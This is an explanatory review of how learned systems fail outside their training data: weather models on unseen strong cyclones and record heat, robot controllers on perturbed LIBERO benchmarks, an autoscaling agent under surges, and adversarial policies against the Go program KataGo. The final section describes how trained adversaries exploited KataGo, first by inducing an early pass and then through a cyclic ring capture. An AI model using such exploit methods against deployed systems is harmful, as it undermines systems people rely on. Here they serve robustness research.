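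A learned weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead from its current state, then repeats the step on its own output to forecast further ahead. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and found that such models now match or beat numerical models on most average scores. But averages over the whole globe and every day include little extreme weather. The review also describes a small 2019 experiment in which Scher and Messori trained a network on a simple chaotic system. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on the full range of states, but did very poorly in any part of the range that they had removed from the training data.

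### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on only weak tropical cyclones can forecast the strongest ones. Cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, so they removed from the 1979 to 2015 ERA5 data every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and nearly all storms of Category 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories.

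Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model that takes little computing power to train, on this reduced set and four others. One was complete. A control set lost a random quarter of its snapshots but kept all the strong storms, to test whether having less data could explain a failure. Of the other two, one lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific and one only in the North Atlantic. Because results can depend on a network's random starting weights, they trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and each took about a week on four high-end processors. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

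The networks trained on complete data forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though somewhat too weakly, and the control networks did about as well. The networks trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the predicted pressure fell for about a day, until it neared 988 hPa, then almost stopped falling and barely got below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

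In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from the complete and control networks reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at once and then slowly recovering to about Category 3 over five days. Nothing in the output pointed to a problem, so a forecaster who trusted the forecasts because 255 of them agreed would have been misled.

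Ordinary quality checks would have missed the fault too. The networks trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and storms of Category 1 and 2. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare.

The reduced training set still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Storms in the middle latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

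Training on strong tropical storms from one ocean helped the networks forecast strong storms in another where they had seen none. The networks that had seen no strong storms in the western Pacific still forecast strengthening for every test storm there, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as the networks trained on complete data. The networks that had seen no strong storms in the North Atlantic also did much better than those that had seen none anywhere. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs implicitly indicate the location, and a network could have learned that one ocean has only weak storms. They suggest that the remaining shortfall may come from having fewer strong storms to learn from.

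A lack of physical realism doesn't seem to explain the failure. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient roughly balances the Coriolis and centrifugal forces. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, but the networks trained on complete data violated it about as badly. Enforcing this balance might therefore not improve forecasts of unseen storms.

The experiment used one fairly old model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect the result to apply to other learned models because those models are trained similarly, but they did not test this because of the cost of training. The gap between the training and test storms was also wide, from Category 2 to Category 5, so the result is weaker evidence about storms only slightly stronger than those in the training data. Still, the forecast storms stopped strengthening soon after their pressure fell below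 988 hPa, which suggests that these networks could extrapolate only a little.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests trained models on records set after their training data ended. It counts a record whenever the temperature or wind at a point on land was more extreme than anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are not independent, since a single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points and on several days.

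One study compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the most detailed single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

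The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the new record beat the old one, as if the forecasts were softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES showed this pattern much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing numerical models too quickly.

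Two replies followed in October 2026. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) questioned how the study measured errors. Following common practice, Zhang and colleagues had scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same data. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors of forecasts made two days ahead, for the records that ERA5 shows in 2020.

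| Records | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against HRES analysis | GraphCast against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, each model outperforms the other on the data closest to its own. The same reversal appears in ordinary weather, so it has little to do with record-breaking extremes. The original study compared HRES on its own analysis with GraphCast on ERA5. For heat, this gives 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast, which makes HRES look far better. For wind, HRES outperforms GraphCast on both datasets, so that part of the original finding is better supported.

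Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on HRES analyses. They scored both models against those analyses, and HRES still scored better. The fine-tuning data ran from 2016 to 2021 and included the test years, which should have helped GraphCast. But the HRES analysis comes from the same numerical model as the HRES forecast and may share its biases.

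### Why a forecast of the average looks too mild

The other objection is that the learned models and HRES forecast different things. GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimise average error, which pushes their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes, while HRES is a single simulation of one possible outcome.

Suppose that, given everything known today, tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, and that the old record is 41 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 40 °C, and its errors cancel out over many such days. On days that break the record, the temperature averages 43 °C, so the forecast is on average 3 degrees too low. On days that beat the record by more than 2 degrees, the temperature is 44 °C and the forecast is 4 degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the margin even though the forecast of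 the average is perfect and nothing caps it. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that any ideal forecast of the average behaves this way when the forecaster's information is held fixed. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues saw therefore do not by themselves prove a failure to extrapolate.

In the example, a forecast of the average also never predicts a record, though records occur on 40% of such days. A forecast chosen at random from the five temperatures would predict records at the right rate. This difference may explain why HRES forecast about the right number of records while the learned models forecast too few.

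But averaging doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. On record days, the random picks would also average 40 °C, and their typical error would be 4.2 degrees, compared with 3.2 for the average forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as having better information, leaning towards extremes in general, or being scored against its own analysis. Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap at short lead times, when the range of possible outcomes is narrow and averaging should matter least.

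The second reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), relies more heavily on the averaging argument. It reports that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's numerical ensemble on more than 80% of heat records, and attributes this to HRES being a single simulation. But a random pick in the example would be warmer than the average only 40% of the time, so HRES probably either had extra information or generally ran warmer than the ensemble.

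A better test scores the probability a forecast gave to a record on every day, including days without one. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, an honest forecast of 40% scores 0.24 on average, where lower is better. Always forecasting 0% scores 0.40, and always forecasting 100% scores 0.60. But on record days alone, a forecaster who always predicts a record gets a perfect score of 0. Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes therefore rewards false alarms, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues were aware of it and also checked cases where the forecasts, rather than the observations, exceeded the old record, and HRES did better there too.

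### Learned ensembles on record weather

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 20 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of a new record is 40%. Weather centres have long produced ensembles by running numerical models many times, so the two kinds can be compared directly.

Wessel and colleagues compared how well two of Google DeepMind's learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and ECMWF's numerical ensemble forecast heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the numerical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the numerical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. During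 the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was above every forecast in the numerical ensemble, even 12 hours ahead.

Many of the numerical ensemble's misses seem to have occurred because its raw forecasts near the ground were too cool and too narrowly spread. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction, fitted to the ensemble's errors in earlier years, the share of records above every forecast fell to between 9 and 16%, as low as for the learned models. But the correction improved the Brier score for records by only 14%, so the learned models kept a lead.

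These figures use the HRES analysis as the truth. With ERA5 instead, the numerical ensemble beat both learned ones on records at some lead times. The two datasets disagree on many records. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the HRES analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles also did better on this test, by 7 to 10% at a lead time of three days and by 16 to 19% at three and a half days. Both analyses already use data from these stations, but the learned models did not train on the station data directly.

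Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind, also in 2022. They measured records against 1979 to 2021, a stricter standard than the 1979 to 2017 baseline in the other reply, because WeatherNext 2's training data ran through 2021. Their main score combines the probability of a record with its predicted size and ignores differences below the old record. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles beat the numerical one by 18 to 34% on heat and 34 to 41% on cold, with ERA5 as the truth. Ten days ahead, the leads shrank to 2 to 10% on heat and 9 to 17% on cold.

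The wind results were weaker. At two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles beat the numerical ensemble by 16 to 19%, but the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse. For winds far beyond the old record, two of the first three were about 5% worse than the numerical ensemble at ten days. When the forecasts were scored against the HRES analysis, only WeatherNext 2 was clearly better on wind.

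For heat that beat the old record by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation, the learned ensembles' lead over the numerical ensemble in two-day forecasts grew to between 55 and 62%. This is weak evidence of successful extrapolation, because only 28 cases were that extreme and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from days when no such record fell. The numerical ensemble had predicted these records about eight times too often, so the learned ensembles won mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's overall forecast was 18% worse than the numerical one. The evidence is better for extreme cold, where WeatherNext 2's error beyond the old record was about half the numerical ensemble's across 203 cases.

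Messori and colleagues still judge that numerical models forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models do. But only a handful of the 73 studies they reviewed address records explicitly, and most of these test models that give a single forecast. The review also leaves out work not yet published in journals, such as the two replies. For heat, the replies are now better evidence of what learned ensembles can do.

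### Extrapolation and transfer

Zhang's study and both replies define a record by location. In July 2022, for example, the United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time, but a global model had trained on decades of 40-degree days elsewhere. Sun and colleagues instead removed a class of storm from the training data everywhere, so their test storms lay outside the support of that data, where there is no theoretical guarantee. The replies don't contradict their experiment, because a model can forecast local records by transferring what it learned in other places even if it can't extrapolate from weak events to stronger ones.

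On 16 April 2024, a station in the United Arab Emirates recorded 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, and Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). The storm brought about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, attribute this to translocation, their term for a model applying what it learned from similar storms in other regions. They found no evidence that GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker storms.

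One storm can't establish this explanation, because after a successful forecast it's usually possible to find a similar event somewhere in a global archive. The experiment on ocean basins provides stronger support because the researchers controlled which storms each network saw. Strong storms in one ocean improved forecasts in another. Low pressure in a middle-latitude storm did not help, so transfer seems to require an event with the same physical causes, not just similar pressure readings.

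Transfer between regions works well for weather partly because the whole planet follows the same physics and ERA5 covers all of it. Data on one war or one city's traffic covers far fewer places where a similar event could already have happened. A situation can also be unfamiliar without breaking any record. Messori and colleagues cite a model that forecast cold spells in Europe and Asia three to four weeks ahead but did worse on one with an unusual wind pattern that had few parallels in its training data.

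Neither reply shows how a learned ensemble would handle a class of event absent everywhere in its training data, because neither includes an experiment with events removed from that data. Wessel and colleagues suggest such experiments as a next step, and say it is still unknown whether learned models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. Zhang and colleagues expect ensembles to struggle as single forecasts do, since both learn from the same history. This is plausible, but an ensemble might give some probability to a storm stronger than any before it, whereas the Hurricane Lee forecasts were all falsely reassuring.

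### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Recent hurricane seasons show how well learned models can forecast storms similar to those in their training data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's numerical ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than the numerical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It also located the strongest winds more accurately. But it underestimated peak wind speeds, while the numerical ensemble stayed within about 10% of the reference values.

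The weak winds may come from the training data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model trained on it learns storms that are too weak. Later fine-tuning on HRES analyses, which have stronger winds, at most reduced this bias in FGN.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's hurricane model was the most accurate publicly available guide to storm paths in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. Through 6 September, its path forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by up to 30% at five days, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the Center's. Google DeepMind's own announcement, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), says the model provides up to an extra day of warning.

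In the best-known case, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, in early October. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first predicted a path further west, towards southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. Some other learned models did worse than DeepMind's, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

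Isaias was a Category 2 storm at landfall, well within the range of past hurricanes, and the model mainly succeeded in predicting its path. FourCastNet could predict the paths of Category 5 storms even when its training data contained no strong storms, so a good path forecast is weak evidence that a model can predict intensities absent from its training data. Similarly, GraphCast located the record rain in Henan, China, in July 2021 better than HRES did but underestimated the total by more, according to Messori and colleagues. Three to four days before a record cold front over the US High Plains in December 2022, learned models predicted its timing better than numerical models did but did not predict how sharply the temperature would drop.

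## Perturbation tests of learned robots and controllers

The weather experiments removed events from the training data, whereas a perturbation test keeps the training data fixed and changes the conditions of use. Testers train a controller on a set of recordings and measure how often it completes its tasks under the original conditions. They then change only one factor, such as the position of a camera, and measure again.

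Many of these tests use vision-language-action models, robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They learn mostly from demonstrations, recordings of a person operating a robot. Demonstrations are scarce because each one takes a person's time and shows one robot doing one task. OpenVLA, an openly available model, initially trained on more than 970,000 demonstrations from many robots and tasks, but developers usually have far fewer for the task they care about. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 180 demonstrations of one task and 308 of another to train a real two-armed robot. The robot succeeded in 58% and 70% of trials, respectively.

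The usual test bed is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves items such as soup tins and bowls around a table. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that the 50 demonstrations for each task all show almost the same layout. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard test scenes repeat that layout, with shifts in the objects' positions too small to see. A high score therefore shows that a robot can repeat a task in that layout, but not that it can do so in a different one.

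### Moved objects and changed tasks

LIBERO-PRO is a version of the LIBERO benchmark that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. Success rates above 90% on the standard tests fell to near zero when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time in one of the four groups of tasks when objects were moved. As objects were moved gradually farther from their usual places, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 failed at about 0.4.

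An average over all five kinds of change hides this. According to Singh and Kanjilal's account of the public leaderboard, OpenVLA scores 52% overall although it solves none of the tests with moved objects or new tasks. It gets its points from tests such as those with reworded instructions, where the old movement still works. The best earlier model, π0.5, scores 53% overall but averages only 11% on moved objects and new tasks.

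Part of the collapse on new tasks comes from which instruction testers gave the robot. The leaderboard lists 1% for π0.5, but an independent evaluation that used the instruction stored with each test got 26%. The drop is still large. This problem shouldn't affect the tests with moved objects, because the task there stays the same.

### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, several of them variants of OpenVLA, under seven kinds of change. The table gives the models' average fall in success under each kind.

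| Change | What varied | Average fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, viewpoint and direction | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | Angles of the arm's joints | 60 |
| Image noise | Blur, fog and distortion | 40 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 30 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
| Instruction | Wording | 25 |
| Background | Textures of the room and table | 23 |

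The two most harmful changes, moving the camera and starting the arm in a new pose, alter the relationship between what the robot senses and how it must move. If the camera moves, the same tin appears in a different part of the image. If the arm starts in a new pose, it needs a different path to the tin and passes through states that the demonstrations don't cover, where errors can compound. A new wall texture doesn't change the correct movement.

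The ranking also depends on how much the testers changed each factor. Fei and colleagues moved the camera to up to twice its original distance and rotated it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. Many people would consider that a bigger change than a repainted wall, but the two have no common scale for comparison.

A second camera on the robot's wrist greatly reduced the drop in performance when the main camera was moved. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, lost 37 points with the wrist camera, while a variant without it lost 79. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view of a nearby object stays much the same when the main camera's position changes.

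A robot moved to a new building usually faces several changes at once, and testing one factor at a time can make its controller look more robust than it is. Suppose a moved camera leaves a robot with 60% of its normal success rate and a new starting pose leaves it with 40%. If the two effects were independent, the robot would keep 24% under both changes. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition, and success was consistently lower than multiplying the separate effects would predict.

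### Signs of memorised movements

The failures suggest that the models had largely memorised where to move. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper. When they put a tin of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. The arm also made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters.

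Fei and colleagues similarly found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one on the group of tasks that involve picking out one object. It did much worse on long tasks with several steps. When they changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, usually because the robot picked up the original object. Rewording an instruction had a fairly small effect in the main tests, probably because the words had so little influence.

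When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, however, the robots' success rate fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the main camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. The images evidently guided the movement, at least near the object, even if the general direction of the reach came from memory.

The training data made this outcome likely. If the soup is in the same place in all 50 demonstrations, "reach for the soup" and "reach for this spot" describe what the person did equally well, and neither a bigger network nor more demonstrations of the same layout can resolve the ambiguity. Shaya's radar network had the same problem with background clutter that always accompanied one type of vehicle.

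Memorised movements also don't combine well. Zhou and colleagues' robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction asked for both in sequence.

Singh and Kanjilal checked whether a controller could avoid this dependence. They trained their model, RageVLA, on demonstrations they had rearranged by computer, and gave it a list of the objects' positions, which a separate network estimates from the camera image. On LIBERO-PRO, it averaged 55% success on moved objects and new tasks. To test whether it used the positions, they shuffled the list but left the camera images correct. Success on one group of standard tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas a controller that replayed a memorised path would have been largely unaffected.

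### Scores in 2026

LIBERO-Plus is also a public benchmark, with 10,030 variants of 40 LIBERO tasks. Later models score considerably higher on it, but published scores are hard to compare. Some developers train on the same kinds of changes that LIBERO-Plus tests, some train a separate model for each of the four groups of tasks, and *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of the variants. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) warns that even scores in the same table can come from models that differ in size, design and training data, so readers can't tell from the scores which of these differences caused an improvement.

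The next table therefore includes only models that share a protocol. Each column shows results for a single model that was trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations and then attempted all 10,030 variants. The first column is a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues tested in 2025. The others are SimpleMemVLA and a version of ABot-M0 that Ma, Chen and colleagues trained and tested in *RoboSeed* (2026).

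| Change | OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 (%) | SimpleMemVLA, 2026 (%) | ABot-M0, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 76.9 | 65.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 68.4 | 60.8 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 74.2 | 90.2 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 96.4 | 94.9 |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 68.6 | 83.9 |
| Background | 91.0 | 96.8 | 94.1 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 78.4 | 80.0 |

Most of the improvement came on tests that change the robot's starting pose, where success roughly tripled. The gap between the two newer models is small enough that another training run might reverse it. Both still do much worse than on the standard tests. ABot-M0, for example, fails 3% of the time on standard LIBERO and 20% on LIBERO-Plus.

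Weak points also differ between models with similar total scores. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each group of tasks and reached 77.3% overall, with 88.4% for camera changes but only 36.6% for new starting poses. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports 41.5% for camera changes and 73.5% for new starting poses. A buyer therefore couldn't use the total score to choose a model for a workshop where people often bump the camera.

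Success still falls steeply with difficulty. LIBERO-Plus sorts its variants into five levels, and *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that a model trained only on standard LIBERO drops from 80.4% success on the easiest level to 53.3% on the hardest. Fei and colleagues set the levels by counting how many of four older models solved each variant, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. The levels therefore don't measure how far the camera moved or how dim the light was. Some decline is to be expected, since newer models probably fail on many of the same variants. However, this newer model solves more than half of the variants that none of the four older models solved.

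The choice of variants also slightly favours new models. Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or most of their test models had solved. This lowers the scores of those test models more than it lowers the score of a new model with different weaknesses. The effect seems modest, since OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with a moved camera fell only from 59.7% to 56.4% after the selection.

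In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose model that reasons in words. They used no demonstrations and instead rewarded the model whenever it completed a task in simulation. It succeeds in only 74.4% of standard LIBERO trials, well below models that learn from demonstrations, but it still succeeds in 57.4% when it has to do a new task in a familiar scene. Tang and colleagues compare this with 0.75% for π0.5, but that figure comes from Zhou and colleagues' results, so the 26% from the independent evaluation is probably a fairer comparison. The new model's success rate is still more than twice as high, which fits the idea that copying a few nearly identical demonstrations encourages memorised movements.

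### A resource controller under sudden surges

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, ran a similar test on software that decides how many copies of an online service to run. Too few copies make the service slow or cause errors, and too many waste money. In their simulation, a learned agent could add or remove up to two copies every 15 seconds and run at most ten. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Here the reward penalised both cost and missed service targets.

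Zhang and colleagues trained six kinds of agent, five times each, on a single workload in which demand drifted at random between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They then tested the agents on this workload and five others without retraining. They compared the agents with a fixed rule from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running online services. The rule multiplies the current number of copies of the service by the processor load, divides by a target of 70% and rounds up. If four copies are 90% busy, the rule gives 4 × 90/70, or about 5.1, which rounds up to six copies.

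The table compares the rule with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm whose ranking varied least between workloads. Lower numbers are better.

| Workload | Missed targets, PPO | Missed targets, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, cyclical or steadily rising | 0 | 0 |
| Random drift (the training workload) | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Random bursts | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| Sudden tripling of demand | 19.1 | 15.0 |

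The paper defines these numbers as counts of time steps, but the worst agent's count is 989 in a run of 240 steps, so the numbers are useful only for comparing controllers.

PPO met its targets on the calm workloads but missed them on the surges. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to a failure to extrapolate to traffic unlike its training data, but the evidence for this is weak. PPO missed almost as many targets on its training workload as on the bursts, so the bursts may be harder than the calm workloads for any controller. On the sudden tripling, its results varied so much between training runs (standard deviation 17.8) that the difference from the training workload could be chance. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, the researchers would have needed to compare PPO with an agent trained on surges, as the hurricane experiment did with networks trained on strong storms.

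The fixed rule did well on calm workloads, but not on every surge. It was the cheapest controller on all six workloads, except for an agent that always ran a single copy and usually missed its targets by a huge margin. When demand tripled, the rule did slightly better than PPO, though its result was within the spread of PPO's results. On random bursts, it missed more than twice as many targets as PPO, which cost 24% more to run.

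The rule does well on calm workloads because processor load follows demand closely and the same arithmetic works at any level of demand. The 70% target leaves some spare capacity for gradual increases. The rule also wasn't learned from data, so no workload can fall outside its training distribution. But its designers assumed that a controller can wait for the load to rise before it responds, and this assumption is false during a burst.

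The rule may also have struggled with bursts because the simulator caps reported processor load at 100%. When two copies are fully busy, the rule computes 2 × 100/70, or about 2.9, and so runs three, even if demand has tripled and the service needs six. PPO could add two copies in one step and kept more copies running on average, which is probably why it handled bursts better and cost more.

These results come from a simulation of one service, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might have improved the agents. The results therefore don't show that fixed rules are generally more robust than learned controllers. They do show why a perturbation test needs a simple controller for comparison. PPO missed 13.7 targets on the bursts, which would look like a plain failure if we didn't know that the rule missed 30.

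### Designed changes and public benchmarks

LIBERO-Plus doesn't vary the weight or slipperiness of objects, so a high score doesn't show that a robot trained on empty bottles can lift a full one. It draws its changes at random from ranges the researchers chose, and nobody knows how often a robot in a factory or kitchen would meet each of them. An overall score of 80% is an average over those changes, so it doesn't mean that a robot would succeed 80% of the time in a new place.

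Some designers try to choose more realistic changes. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the hardware set-up, including the camera's position and the table's height, which could easily differ between installations of the same robot. In one group of tasks, changing the camera's position lowered π0.5's success rate from 98.4% to 75.2%. This figure is more useful to someone installing a robot, but it still depends on the researchers' judgement of how far a camera is likely to move.

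Public benchmarks also influence later models. Developers who know that moved objects and new camera angles cause failures can choose designs and training data to handle those particular changes, even if they never train on the test scenes. Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but in training they varied the objects' positions, the surroundings and the wording, all of which the benchmark tests. They didn't vary the objects' colours or textures, and their smaller model scored lowest on the benchmark in long tasks with changed object appearance. The model was least robust to the factor that its training didn't vary, so its good scores elsewhere are poor evidence of how it would handle changes that neither the benchmark nor the developers have considered.

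## Experiments with opponents who find new tactics

LIBERO-Plus draws its changes at random, whereas an opponent looks for the situations that a system handles worst. A program that fails in only one of 1,000 equally common kinds of situation has an average success rate of 99.9%, but an opponent who can cause that situation at will can beat it every time.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests how a trained player performs in small poker games when some of its possible actions are removed, either at random or by an adversary. In one test, the player's average score fell from −0.13 to −0.89 with random removal and to −1.89 with the adversary, a drop 2.3 times as large.

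Self-play, in which a game-playing program learns by playing against itself, gives some reason to expect protection against new tactics. Each player is trained to exploit the other's mistakes, so training should expose any weakness that is easy to find. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs only approximate this.

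### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses these outputs to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo outplays the best humans with as few as 128 visits.

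Their attacker was an adversarial policy, an opponent trained to exploit one particular system. They froze KataGo's network and trained the adversary by having it play against KataGo, starting with random weights and learning only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so training began against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. After it reached the latest one, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits.

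The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere, which stopped KataGo from scoring the areas around them. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. At its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points, but it lost by 86.

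KataGo had trained under the rules used to score these games, but its losses could still be seen as a quirk of those rules, because human players would have agreed to remove the scattered stones before scoring. Wang and colleagues therefore added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all of its 1,000 test games. The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness.

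### The cyclic attack

In the new attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones and fails to detect that the ring is in danger. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game against KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary opens with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board, where KataGo can easily trap it. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. From move 74, the adversary takes more than 100 moves to surround the ring, using the trapped stones inside it and new ones outside. For most of that time, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that even a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. After the adversary's move 189, the ring can't escape, and its capture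 puts KataGo far behind in a game it had been winning by a huge margin.

In most games that KataGo lost this way, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture. As with the forecasts of Hurricane Lee, KataGo's estimates gave no useful warning.

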